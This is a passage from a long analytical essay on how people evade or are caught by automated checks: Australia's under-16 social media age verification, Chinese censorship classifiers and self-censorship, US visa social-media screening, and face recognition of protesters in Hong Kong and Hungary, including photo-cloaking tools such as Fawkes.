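| A new account after the platform closed the old one | 8.5% |
| A VPN | 7.4% |

Half of these children were on a platform that had never checked their age, so the survey is better evidence of how rarely platforms checked than of how easily children can fool a check. The British Medical Journal study points more to deception, since two thirds of under-age users stayed online by declaring an age over 16 or posting a selfie that the platform accepted. Both findings can be true, because a platform has less reason to question an account that already gives an adult's age.

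Some platforms also introduced errors into correct records. eSafety found that at least one had written to users who had truthfully said they were under 16, inviting them to take an age check in case they had given the wrong age. Facial estimates are least reliable close to the threshold, so this gave 14- and 15-year-olds a good chance of being wrongly recorded as 16 or older. In the example above, even with a pass mark of 18, about one in six 15-year-olds would have passed.

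In October 2026 the communications minister said she expected legal action against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. Parliament has doubled the maximum penalty to A$109.2 million.

### Fewer children, or children recorded as adults

When a platform reports fewer minors, they may have left, or the platform may no longer be identifying them as minors. The table shows how the platform's records can change when a child whose account lists her true age responds to the rule.

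| What the child does | Change in the platform's records | What really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stops using social media | One minor fewer | She left |
| Moves to a service without checks | One minor fewer | She is on social media elsewhere |
| Passes a check as 16 or over | One minor fewer, one older user more | She kept her account |
| Watches without an account | One minor fewer, one more visitor of unknown age | She stayed, with fewer functions |
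| Uses a parent's account | One minor fewer, a busier adult account | She stayed |
| Connects through another country | One minor fewer in Australia, perhaps one more user abroad | She stayed |

Suppose 1,000 children aged 15 take a facial age check with a pass mark of 18. The software passes 159 of them, and the platform closes the other 841 accounts. If those 841 children keep watching without logging in, all 1,000 still use the platform, but its count of minors has fallen from 1,000 to zero.

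Deception puts a false age on a real account, so the platform may show a 15-year-old what it would show an adult. It also makes the platform's statistics on older users less accurate, because some of those users are children. When a child avoids the check by going elsewhere, the platform learns nothing about them, much as a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

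False ages can also spoil later attempts to find minors. Wiggin's *Age assurance* explains that many platforms ask for a user's age and then apply *age inference*, in which a model estimates from her activity whether she is a child. If a platform trained such a model on the ages in its own records, each child listed as 17 would make the model more likely to treat childish behaviour as normal at 17. Children who only wanted to keep their accounts would together have poisoned the training data. Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of these models and believes that they may have missed large numbers of children. Age inference also can't keep a child from starting to use a service, because it relies on data about her activity there.

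The rule also affects honest children first, because the easiest accounts for a platform to close are those that give an age under 16. The platform may never contact a child who gave a false, earlier birth date years ago. Over time, a growing share of the remaining under-age users will have false ages on record, and younger children who see this have a reason to lie when they sign up.

Evidence from outside the platforms can help to distinguish children who left from children whom the platforms now count as adults. eSafety saw no notable change in complaints of cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving under-age accounts in January and February 2026 compared with a year earlier. But parents are becoming a less reliable source. Among children who had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. This may partly explain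 why an earlier eSafety survey of parents showed a larger fall in account ownership, from 49.7% to 31.3%, although that survey also covered 8- and 9-year-olds.

### Partial deterrence and who pays for it

Supporters of the Australian rule argue that it can succeed without stopping every child. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, compares the rule to compulsory seat belts, which met objections in the 1970s before people accepted them, according to Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online*. Partial deterrence is also more useful on social media than it would be against loan fraud. A child wants an account largely because her friends have them, so each friend who leaves gives her less reason to evade the check.

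There are early signs of such an effect. The share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. But use fell by only about four percentage points, less than children's beliefs about it changed. If children notice how little their friends' use has fallen, they could return to their old beliefs.

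In Britain, Ofcom's research suggests that age checks deter many of the children who try to reach pornography. A check that a determined teenager could defeat may still deter a child who is only curious. Similarly, a child who loses her account but can still watch as a guest cannot post or receive messages, so she avoids some of the risks that led to the rule.

The opposing argument is that age checks mostly burden people who follow the rules. A child who gave her real birthday loses her account while a classmate who lied keeps his. Adults who look young have to hand over documents, and websites that introduce checks lose visitors to those that don't. Many of the pornography services described in Ofcom's report lost revenue this way, although the checks themselves were not prohibitively expensive.

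Age checks could cause more problems under Britain's planned ban on social media for under-16s, which the government expects to bring in during spring 2027. In October 2026 Ofcom named four methods that could reliably show that a user is 16: matching a photo identity document, digital identity services, bank-based checks and facial age estimation. According to TLT's *Determining User Age* (2026), a law firm's summary, there are fewer ways to check for 16 than for 18, and some 16- and 17-year-olds may have to get photo identification. VPNLab.io's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), an article on a site that compares VPNs, reports that 150,000 people in that age group have neither a passport nor a driving licence.

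Some honest users without a passport could get a free proof-of-age card, which would reduce the burden on them but not remove it. The Australian results suggest that platforms could catch many more children by checking accounts they have not yet checked, before raising the pass mark for everyone. More honest users would still have to take a check, and a 17-year-old without a passport would have to do more to keep her account than a 14-year-old who borrows her older brother's passport.

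## Monitoring of political speech online

People whose governments monitor what they post may want to hide an opinion, most simply by keeping it to themselves. *Self-censorship* means withholding or disguising an opinion for fear of the consequences. It protects the person who does it and leaves gaps in the records that censors use to train their models.

Researchers have studied the monitoring of political speech online most closely in China, where platforms such as Weibo, a microblogging service, censor posts in cooperation with the government. Weibo users who disguise their criticism are trying to evade detection, much as spammers do. But unlike spammers, who earn nothing if they give up, critics can stay out of trouble by keeping quiet.

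### From keyword lists to trained models

The simplest automated censor is a list of banned words. The platform blocks any post that contains one, or sends it to a person for review. A list needs no training examples, so a platform can add a term within minutes of an unexpected event. But it ignores context, and a user can often get past it with a misspelling.

Sudden bans on innocent-looking phrases still happen. In September 2025 a live broadcast caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who sent a colleague a joke about "immortality". The message stayed visible on his computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it. A second user tried the phrase with the same result.

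A trained classifier learns from posts that censors have already deleted or left alone. One of the simplest kinds, logistic regression, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a post:

chance of deletion = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Each x is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't, each w is that word's weight, and b sets the chance of deletion for a post with none of the listed words. Suppose, in an English example, that b is −4 and the weights are 2.5 for "strike", 1 for "factory" and −3 for "bowling". A post containing "factory" and "strike" then has a 38% chance of deletion, and one containing "bowling" and "strike" has a 1% chance.

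*A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025) compared four logistic regressions with BERT, a language model that processes each word in the context of the words around it. The researchers trained the models on a random sample of Weibo posts, labeled by whether censors had removed them, and BERT predicted removals best. This suggests that context helps, although a model that imitates censorship from outside may work quite differently from the platform's own system.

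Topic alone does not reliably predict which posts censors delete. *Assessing Post Deletion in Sina Weibo* (2019) used trained classifiers to sort text and images into 14 categories and found that censors often removed posts about protests but were less likely to remove posts about rainstorms. The only indicator that held across topics was sentiment, or how positive or negative a post was. Deleted posts in these categories disappeared in less than three hours on average. Earlier research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors targeted posts that might stir people to act together, according to *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship* (2020), which also notes that Weibo's methods range from keyword filters to monitoring individual users.

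China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, too many for human reviewers to follow. Law describes how software scans everything first and people decide the ambiguous cases.

In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) studied a commercial version of such software, which a leading Chinese internet company had developed and sold to others. They compared the software's decisions with those of human censors and found a notable gap. They also examined how disguised keywords affected it and whether it treated calls for collective action differently from other political threats. In their view, its main strength is profiling users and categorising information on a large scale, which supports the other methods of control.

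A gap between the software's decisions and those of human censors matters a great deal if a platform relies on the software to delete posts. But if the software mainly flags accounts for human reviewers, it can be wrong about many individual posts and still be useful, because a user who writes hundreds of posts has to disguise nearly all of them to avoid notice. The gap also doesn't show which side made the mistakes, since human censors follow instructions that can change overnight.

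### Silence, coded words and pictures

Suppose 1,000 people in a city want to complain online about a factory that pollutes the river. The platform deletes the first complaints, the police visit some of the writers, and 900 of the 1,000 stay silent. The platform's next training set contains 100 complaints where it might have had 1,000. The remaining writers are unusually bold or careless, so they may write differently from the 900. If a chemical spill later makes the 900 angry enough to speak, the classifier will have been trained on few posts like theirs.

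A censor who left a few randomly chosen complaints online instead of removing them would learn little about the 900 people who wrote nothing. A lender, by contrast, can learn about the applicants it normally refuses by granting loans to a few of them at random.

The 900 complainers could also use a code phrase. Chinese internet users have long written "river crab" to mean censorship, because in Chinese it sounds like "harmony", which officials used as a euphemism for censorship. Suppose that 2,000 posts a week mention river crabs, all of them about food, and that the 900 complainers adopt the phrase. The old classifier treats it as harmless and lets all 2,900 posts through. A ban on the phrase would remove the 2,000 posts about food along with the 900 complaints. If the platform retrains its model, the phrase becomes weak evidence of dissent, since 31% of the posts that contain it are complaints.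 The complainers can then switch to another phrase.

Coded complaints affect the model much like the old attack on spam filters that turned ordinary words into signs of spam. Unlike silence, coded complaints remain in the data, so a human reviewer who works out the code can go back and label every post that used it. Codes also have to spread to be useful, and a censor can learn a phrase that thousands of strangers understand.

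People can put a political message in a picture instead of text. Platforms respond with image recognition, but some images contain little to recognise. During protests against China's covid restrictions in November 2022, for example, people held up blank sheets of paper. A model could learn to detect blank paper, but it would also flag many images unrelated to the protests.

Censorship can also affect how a model represents words that nobody has banned. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained word embeddings on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. The two sets of embeddings linked very different adjectives to ideas such as democracy, freedom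 and collective action. Developers often build language software on such embeddings, so these differences can pass into systems whose makers never chose to censor anything.

### Yang's test of censored training data

In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, the political scientist Eddie Yang (2023) proposed that more repression makes automated censorship worse because it removes the examples a censor needs, and he tested this on Chinese data. The title comes from an older idea that dictators who suppress criticism can't tell what people think of them. Some writers had expected machine learning to solve this problem by giving rulers enough data to know their citizens' opinions without letting anyone voice them.

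According to Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Yang started with about 10 million Weibo posts and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company, which neither he nor Farrell names. This brought the test closer to what censors do than a model built in a university would have. Farrell was already sympathetic to Yang's argument, since he and two co-authors had made a similar one without the data.

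According to Yang's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased, and it fell further during political crises. The abstract doesn't give the size of these effects, and a small loss of accuracy might make little difference to a censor with thousands of human reviewers.

Yang attributes the larger drop to people revealing their true preferences in a crisis. Angry posts in a crisis may not be more sincere than cautious ones in quiet times, but a model trained in quiet times will do worse whenever people start to write things they didn't write before, whatever their reasons, and that is when the censor most needs it to work.

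Adding more domestic posts barely helped. More data reduces errors caused by a small sample. If one post in a million contains a certain complaint, a collection of 10 million posts has about ten examples and one of 100 million has about a hundred. But if fear has stopped people from making the complaint, neither collection has any examples.

Accounts differ on whether uncensored foreign posts can offset the limit that repression places on accuracy. Farrell reports that accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users. Law writes that academic simulations of this technique found that it does not offset the limit. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a later conference abstract by Yang, keeps the finding that repression limits accuracy but still concludes that the existence of free countries "can help boost AI's ability to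 censor". Farrell's and Law's accounts are compatible if foreign posts restore part of the lost accuracy, the reading that best fits Yang's own words.

The repair is likely to be only partial. People who write in Chinese on Twitter live abroad or have found a way around the block, so they differ from the average Weibo user. They also need coded language less, so a model trained on their plain criticism may not recognise coded criticism, such as a pun about crabs.

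Law advises Chinese citizens on Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that the government can't collect examples of coded language there. This would protect the codes, but it would also give the government more of the plainly worded dissent that is scarce on Chinese platforms. Such dissent seems to have improved the model in Yang's test.

Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda in authoritarian countries can also affect AI systems that companies in democracies train on text from those countries. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) reports that Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries and the Chinese Wikipedia about 1.3 million. He also reports that ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more when asked in Chinese why Mao was a great leader than when asked in English.

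### What a censor can do without accurate predictions

Yang's result matters less to a ruler who only wants people to keep quiet. The training data lacks examples because people didn't write the posts, which is what such a ruler wants. On this argument, poor accuracy becomes a problem only when fear no longer stops people from posting.

People can fear monitoring even when little of it takes place. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) cites research finding that Weibo users who perceived more government intrusion did more to protect themselves. Anastasopoulos and Lian, two political scientists, call exaggerating what AI can detect a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), they argue that the obedience this bluff produces is fragile. It misleads rulers about how many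 people are discontented, and it can end quickly once people see the system fail.

Most rulers also want to know what people think, because hidden anger can turn a small incident into a revolt. Besides public posts, they have other sources, and Farrell mentions opinion polls that only officials may read and petition systems for complaints to the state. Both depend on people trusting that it is safe to be honest, so they share some of the weakness of public posts.

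Private messages could also supply some of the missing examples, since people probably speak more freely to friends than in public. In 2019 a hacker discovered that China Telecom, one of the country's three large internet providers, had been storing customers' chats from WeChat and other services with their names, identity numbers and locations, according to ChinaFile's *I. Meatspace*. Local police used the information to monitor and censor people. But such records would become less useful as people learned that their chats were not private, as the WeChat user whose joke vanished presumably has.

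*Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2024), a review of the research, concludes that censorship, propaganda, surveillance and repression work together as a single system. A test of one classifier therefore measures only part of what the state can do. A platform can pass a doubtful post to a reviewer, who can look at the writer's history, and the police can question the writer. Cost limits how much of this a state can do. A Taiwanese defence institute estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion, and Law thinks the need for human reviewers will keep such costs high.

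Language models may reduce that need, because a model trained on a great deal of text can sometimes infer the meaning of a new pun from its sound and context, while an older classifier needs labelled examples first. Chinese authorities are already using large language models to automate censorship, according to *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI. TechCrunch obtained a leaked dataset that appears to belong to such a system. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, examined it and called it "clear evidence" that the government or its affiliates want to use language models for repression.

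This is better evidence of what the authorities want than of how well the models work. BERT's success at predicting deletions shows that newer methods beat word counts on familiar material. A harder test would train a model only on posts from before a crisis, then test whether it could find the sensitive posts written during the crisis, when people may use new phrases for events that the training data don't cover. Yang's findings suggest that a model would do worse on this test than its accuracy on ordinary days implies.

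### Where to set the threshold

Even a censor with good data has to decide how suspicious a post must look before the state acts on it. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the *calibration dilemma*. If the threshold is low, the state punishes many loyal people and makes enemies of some of them, but if it is high, the state misses real opponents.

Their main argument is that because opponents are so rare, most alarms are about innocent people. The same base-rate problem affects detectors of altered passport photographs.

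The threshold determines how many posts the system flags. Suppose a platform scores a million posts, of which 1,000 contain criticism it wants to stop. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for the harmless posts and 2 for the critical ones.

| Threshold | Critical posts caught | Critical posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 841 | 159 | 158,500 |
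| 2 | 500 | 500 | 22,700 |
| 3 | 159 | 841 | 1,350 |

Self-censorship makes these choices worse because it leaves the model fewer critical posts to learn from. If this lowered the average score of critical posts to 1.5, the platform would have to flag 66,700 harmless posts to catch half of the critical ones, almost three times as many as before.

A better model would improve these results, and the improvement could be very large. If critical posts scored 4 on average, the platform could catch half of them and flag only about 32 harmless posts. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better AI can only shift the trade-off, and that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. Their stronger argument is that such a model would be hard to build and maintain because citizens adapt to it. Officials also distort the figures that reach the centre. They may suppress alerts when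 their superiors want stability and inflate them when their superiors want vigilance, much as Colombian mayors adjusted poverty scores to win votes.

The dilemma is also milder for deleting posts than for punishing people. A loyal user whose harmless post is deleted will be annoyed and may never find out why it disappeared, but a loyal user who is held overnight by the police will remember it. A government can therefore use a low threshold for deletion and a much higher one for arrest. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for filtering content with predictable cues and for identifying people the state already suspects. Their argument is strongest when a state searches for unknown opponents among millions of ordinary citizens.

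They also argue that governments swing between strict and lenient settings, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their example is China's pandemic health code, a green, yellow or red status on people's phones that decided whether they could travel or enter public places. The code confined people without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. After protests spread in November 2022, the government abruptly dropped most of its covid restrictions on 7 December, while continuing to detain some protesters.

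This episode is weaker evidence about political classifiers than it appears. The health code was designed to find infections, and people were angry about nearly three years of lockdowns as well as wrong codes. In the best-known abuse, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest in 2022. The officials knew whom they wanted to stop, so a badly set threshold was not the problem.

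Chinese regulation gives the central government some control over such settings. Since March 2022, large platforms whose recommendation systems can influence public opinion have had to register details of their algorithms and update the filing when the systems change. Officials can see from these filings how a platform has adjusted its model, but not which opinions are missing from the data.

### Visa screening in the United States

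Since 2025 the United States government has used visa holders' posts much more in deciding who may enter or stay, though it doesn't delete them. Most visa applicants have had to list their social media accounts since 2019. In June 2025 the State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public, and in December it extended this to skilled workers applying for H-1B visas.

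An applicant has to identify her own accounts, so coded language protects her less than it protects one Weibo user among millions. Deleting old posts may help if nobody has saved a copy. But according to press reports, the June 2025 instructions directed consular officers to consider whether a hidden or missing online presence was an attempt to conceal something. An applicant who has never used social media can therefore look like one who has just deleted everything. An officer may count her silence against her, whereas in China it would leave a gap in the censor's data.

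The evidence of self-censorship comes largely from lawsuits. In a case brought by university teachers' associations against the government, foreign professors testified in July 2025 that they had held back from protests and political writing after officials began arresting pro-Palestinian students and academics and trying to deport them. In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that the officials had violated the First Amendment right to free speech. Three trade unions sued in October 2025 over the monitoring of social media itself, and said that members had deleted posts or stopped expressing political opinions online. These accounts show that self-censorship occurred, but they are a poor guide to how common it is because the witnesses and unions were trying to prove harm.

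Less is publicly known about AI's role. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas, in a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Testimony at the July trial described more manual work, in which analysts at the Department of Homeland Security wrote reports on student protesters. Many of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hostility to Israel. There is reasonable evidence that officials planned to use AI, but little about which models they used, how often the models were wrong, or how many people lost a visa because of them.

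The calibration dilemma puts less pressure on a visa office than on the Chinese state, which risks a revolt if it punishes too many loyal citizens. Rejected visa applicants mostly live abroad, cannot vote in American elections and can rarely challenge a refusal in court. A consular officer may face an inquiry for admitting someone dangerous but will probably never hear about refusing a harmless student, so the incentives favour a low threshold for refusal.

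## Protesters and face recognition

People who march don't give their names, unlike visa applicants, who have to list their social media accounts. But police who film a march can use face recognition to identify the marchers, then fine or question them weeks later. People who expect this may stay at home, just as they may avoid posting their opinions online.

### Searching for one face among millions

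Police have to compare a marcher's face with every face in a database to name her, a task known as *identification*, whereas a border gate compares one traveller with one passport. The software compares the vector for the marcher's picture with each vector on file and returns either the closest matches or all those above a similarity threshold.

A large database makes wrong matches much more common. Let f be the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people, and N the number of people on file:

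expected wrong matches per search = N × f

With f at 1 in 10,000, the setting NIST uses in its tests of morphed photographs, a search of 8 million faces would return about 800 wrong people. To get fewer than one wrong person per search on average, the police would need f below 1 in 8 million. A threshold that strict would also miss the right person more often, especially in footage of people who are looking away or standing in shadow.

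A protester wants a face recognition search to return no match. At a border gate, a failed match gets a traveller stopped, but in a crowd it usually has no consequences for the protester. This makes her task easier than that of an impostor, who has to resemble a particular person.

### The politics of a robust system

A mask can hide a protester or a bank robber, and face recognition that works despite the mask identifies both. Albert and colleagues conclude that defending such a system is a political act, because it strengthens whoever runs the system against whoever resists it. They point out that the people being scanned often had no say in the system's use. In 2019 DARPA, the American military's research agency, called for machine learning that nobody could deceive, but it did not specify who might try to deceive it.

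Attacks on machine-learning systems can also have legitimate purposes. A photographer can alter pictures of a protest so that software doesn't find the faces in them. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data, which could help someone decide whether to sue a company for using her photograph. A developer who blocks these techniques to stop criminals also blocks the photographer and the person considering a lawsuit.

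The main worry is an arms race. Protesters cover their faces, so the state buys software that can recognise partly covered ones. The protesters turn to clothing or glasses designed to confuse the software, and the state obtains tools that withstand them. Finally, the state identifies people by their irises or the way they walk instead of their faces. Everyone in the street then gives up more information, including people who never tried to hide.

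Albert and colleagues admit that this may seem far-fetched. The first step has happened, but governments have also had an easier response to masks, which is to ban them.

### Masks in Hong Kong and in the laboratory

Many protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 wore masks, partly to hide from cameras and partly to protect themselves from tear gas. Bloomberg reported that year that the police already had face recognition software, but it remained unclear how much they used it on protesters. In October the government used emergency powers to ban face coverings at assemblies, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. Many protesters kept wearing masks. The city's highest court upheld the ban in December 2020, when covid rules required people to wear masks in public.

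The pandemic also prompted NIST to measure how well masks work against the software. It drew masks digitally onto photographs and tested whether programs could match them to unmasked pictures of the same people. In July 2020 it reported that the best programs written before the pandemic failed to match about 0.3% of unmasked pictures and about 5% of masked ones, while many otherwise competent programs failed on 20% to 50% of the masked ones. By December NIST had tested programs submitted since the pandemic began. The best of these made errors on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, and some developers had reduced their errors by as much as a factor of ten.

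These were one-to-one comparisons of fairly good photographs, so a masked face in a crowd would be harder to identify than the figures imply. Still, the figures show how quickly a disguise can stop working. A marcher can choose her mask after learning what current software can do, which gives her an advantage over the police. But if the police keep the recording, the mask also has to work against software they buy later.

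### Should vendors help every customer?

Albert and colleagues direct most of their recommendations at the companies that sell machine-learning systems, drawing on earlier efforts to restrain the spyware trade. They want vendors to adopt the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, and to agree on industry standards for transparency and for vetting customers. A vendor would refuse to sell to governments with poor human rights records and would not help a customer harden its system against peaceful protesters. It would also make its products harder to abuse, for example by logging how customers use them and building in a way to disable them if they are misused. Albert and colleagues also want the engineers who secure these systems to ask how customers will use them.

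Defences against disguise also protect lawful uses of face recognition. They stop a woman from passing a border gate on her sister's passport and a thief from unlocking a stolen phone. Software that copes with scarves and bandages should also reject fewer honest travellers. Progress after 2020 let people pass face checks without taking off their masks during the pandemic, but it also made masks less effective at concealing protesters, whether or not anyone intended it.

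This is a good reason to continue research on robustness, but it doesn't justify helping every customer. A vendor often can't control who uses a published technique, but it can decide whether to send engineers to adapt a system for a police force that is arresting peaceful marchers. Albert and colleagues accept that voluntary measures did not stop governments from abusing spyware, and a government that one vendor refuses can go to another.

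Their proposal that the system log both attacks and ordinary use also has a drawback, because if the police could read the log, they would learn who had tried to hide.

### Altered photographs and the problem of timing

Some people have tried to resist earlier, by spoiling the photographs from which companies build their databases. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) offered a program for people who wanted to post pictures of themselves without helping companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than 3 billion photographs from the internet. The program makes changes too small for people to notice, but large enough to move the picture's vector towards somebody else's. A model trained on the altered pictures is what security researchers call poisoned. It learns the wrong features for that person, so it should fail to recognise her in an ordinary photograph, such as one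 from a street camera.

Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes, their program for altering photos, protected users from face recognition more than 95% of the time, regardless of how the tracker trained its model. It worked every time in their tests of services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They said this protection required users to alter most of the pictures of themselves online. Few people control enough of those pictures, because friends, employers and newspapers also post them. People had downloaded the program half a million times by April 2021.

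*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that altering pictures to defeat face recognition cannot work for long, because the user has to act first. Once a company has copied her altered picture, she can't change that copy. The company can then try every new model that appears, so her alteration has to defeat all of them for as long as her face stays recognisable.

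The test used over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities, and the results are averaged over 20 people who each altered all their pictures in the training set. An older model called WebFace misidentified unprotected people 8% of the time and protected people 55% to 77% of the time, so the tools worked against it, but they worked less well against newer models. The table covers two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey.

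| Tool | Released | Worked against | Failed against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, first version | July 2020 | WebFace, the model it was designed to fool | Every other model tested |
| Fawkes, second version | April 2021 | Several established models | MagFace (March 2021) and an adapted version of OpenAI's CLIP |
| LowKey | January 2021 | All the established models, and MagFace | The adapted version of CLIP |

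A company that didn't want to wait could use the tools itself. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran them on public pictures and trained a model to give similar vectors to the altered and unaltered versions of each picture. The model then recognised protected people as accurately as it recognised everyone else. They also trained a detector that found altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, and they warned that the police might take an interest in people who had tried to hide.

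Updating Fawkes did not restore lost protection. The second version could completely fool one model when used alone, but that model was wrong only 6% of the time when a person had altered half her pictures with the first version and half with the second. One unaltered picture could also weaken the protection considerably, and most people had posted such pictures before these tools existed.

The experiments used tidy collections of celebrity photographs with one person resisting at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. But the argument about timing doesn't depend on those details, and later research has supported it. The Chicago group behind Fawkes later made Glaze and Nightshade, which alter artists' pictures to disrupt image generators. In 2025 Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a program that could detect such alterations and largely remove them. Glaze and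 Nightshade protect art instead of faces, but artists also have to commit to an alteration when they post a picture, while developers can respond later.

Altering pictures posted online protects protesters even less from a government that has taken its own photographs of them. A state can search passport and identity card photographs, which citizens cannot replace with altered versions if an official takes the picture.

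### Hungary's law of 2025

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed, within a day, a law that let police use face recognition on people who attended a banned Pride march. It took effect on 15 April, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Legislative bullying of protesters* (2025). The law banned assemblies that breached a 2021 law against showing or promoting homosexuality and gender change to minors, and made attending one a petty offence with a fine of up to €500.

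*Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), by the Hungarian rights groups Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, describes how Hungarian police identify people with face recognition. Police had been able to use it in criminal investigations since 2015, and since 2024 for petty offences that carried a prison sentence. A new law extended it to every petty offence, including those punishable only by a fine. Police open a case, take an image of a face from their own footage or a security camera, and send it to a system run by the Ministry of Energy. The system compares the face with a national register and returns the five closest matches, from which the police may choose a suspect.

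Assuming the five candidates for each face are different people, at least four of them are wrong. If the police submitted 100,000 faces from a march, they would get 500,000 candidates, at least 400,000 of them wrong. How often an officer picks the wrong candidate is unknown. When the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked for the system's accuracy, the authorities refused to disclose it, and police bodies said they kept no figures on wrongful identifications.

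Covering one's face was a poor alternative because Hungarian law treats it as a violation of the peaceful character of an assembly, whatever the reason, and the penalty is up to a year in prison. A marcher who wore a mask to avoid a €500 fine would therefore have risked a far harsher penalty than the fine.

### Safety in numbers

The city government held the Budapest march in June 2025. Los Angeles Blade (2026) reports more than 100,000 participants, and the three rights groups put the number at several hundred thousand. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, a page by a European organisation that defends civil society groups, reports that observers saw face-recognition vans there. But the authorities announced that they would not open petty-offence cases against participants.

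They pursued the organisers instead. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records that police investigated Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, and in December recommended charging him. In October, about 10,000 people had marched in the smaller city of Pécs despite a ban. Police questioned the organiser, Géza Buzás-Hábel, as a criminal suspect, and he faced up to a year in prison. Organisers have usually given the police their names already, so police can identify them even if they wear masks or march in a crowd.

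A large crowd can protect its members even if the software recognises all of them, because each case still takes work. Suppose the police can process K cases after a march of N people, chosen at random, and that each fine is F:

expected fine per marcher = F × K / N, if N is larger than K

If the penalty F is €500 and the police can process K = 5,000 cases, a marcher in a crowd of 10,000 expects to lose €250, and one in a crowd of 100,000 expects to lose €25. If people are willing to risk €50, a march of more than 50,000 can sustain itself, but a smaller one may shrink until hardly anyone dares to come. Automation raises K. If the police could process 50,000 cases, the march would need more than 500,000 people to keep each marcher's expected loss below €50.

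Nobody knows what K was in Hungary. When the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked how police would handle thousands of identifications at once, the police only cited a rule that related cases "may be merged". The size of the march probably also protected participants for political reasons, since fining 100,000 people less than a year before an election would have been unpopular. The city's involvement also made it less clear that the march was illegal. Budapest is therefore good evidence that participants in a huge march escaped punishment, but weaker evidence that they escaped because of its size. Their safety may also be temporary, since police can keep the footage for as long as a case stays open.

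### What remains of the law

Hungary's government changed in April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Viktor Orbán. On 21 April the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the 2021 law breached EU law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026). GCN's *Charges dropped against Budapest's Mayor for organising Pride* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited the ruling when they dropped the charges against the mayor. By early June they had also dropped the charges against the Pride organisers, according to Amnesty International (2026). Tens of thousands of people joined the next Budapest march that month.

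On 13 October parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the ban on portraying or promoting sexual and gender diversity from the 2021 law. Metro Weekly's *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (2026) adds that Human Rights Watch had warned that the bill kept other provisions used to prohibit Pride. The ban on assemblies refers to the prohibitions in the child-protection rules, so it may forbid little once those prohibitions are removed. But a separate amendment extended face recognition to all petty offences, and this power applies to any protest. It appears to have survived the October vote, though its status is not entirely clear.

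Hungary's use of face recognition to identify people at banned marches may conflict with the EU's AI Act. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited police from using real-time remote face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Identifying people at a banned march is not one of these purposes. The government could reply that its police compare still images after the event, which the Act regulates but does not prohibit. Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee argue that the system works in near-real time, because officers can open a case on the spot, without a judge's permission, and against any number of people. The Act's definition of real time gives their argument some support, since it includes short delays to prevent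 evasion of the rule.

If a court accepted the government's description, the Act's weaker rules for later identification would apply. They forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime or a similar threat, and an offence that carries only a fine may not count as a crime. But those rules, like the ones for credit scoring, do not take effect until December 2027.

No court seems to have decided the question. In 2025 a European Commission spokesman said the Commission would not hesitate to act, heise online's *Pride parades* reported. More than 40 organisations signed a letter urging it to investigate, but ECNL reports that the use of face recognition in Hungary was still unchallenged a year later.

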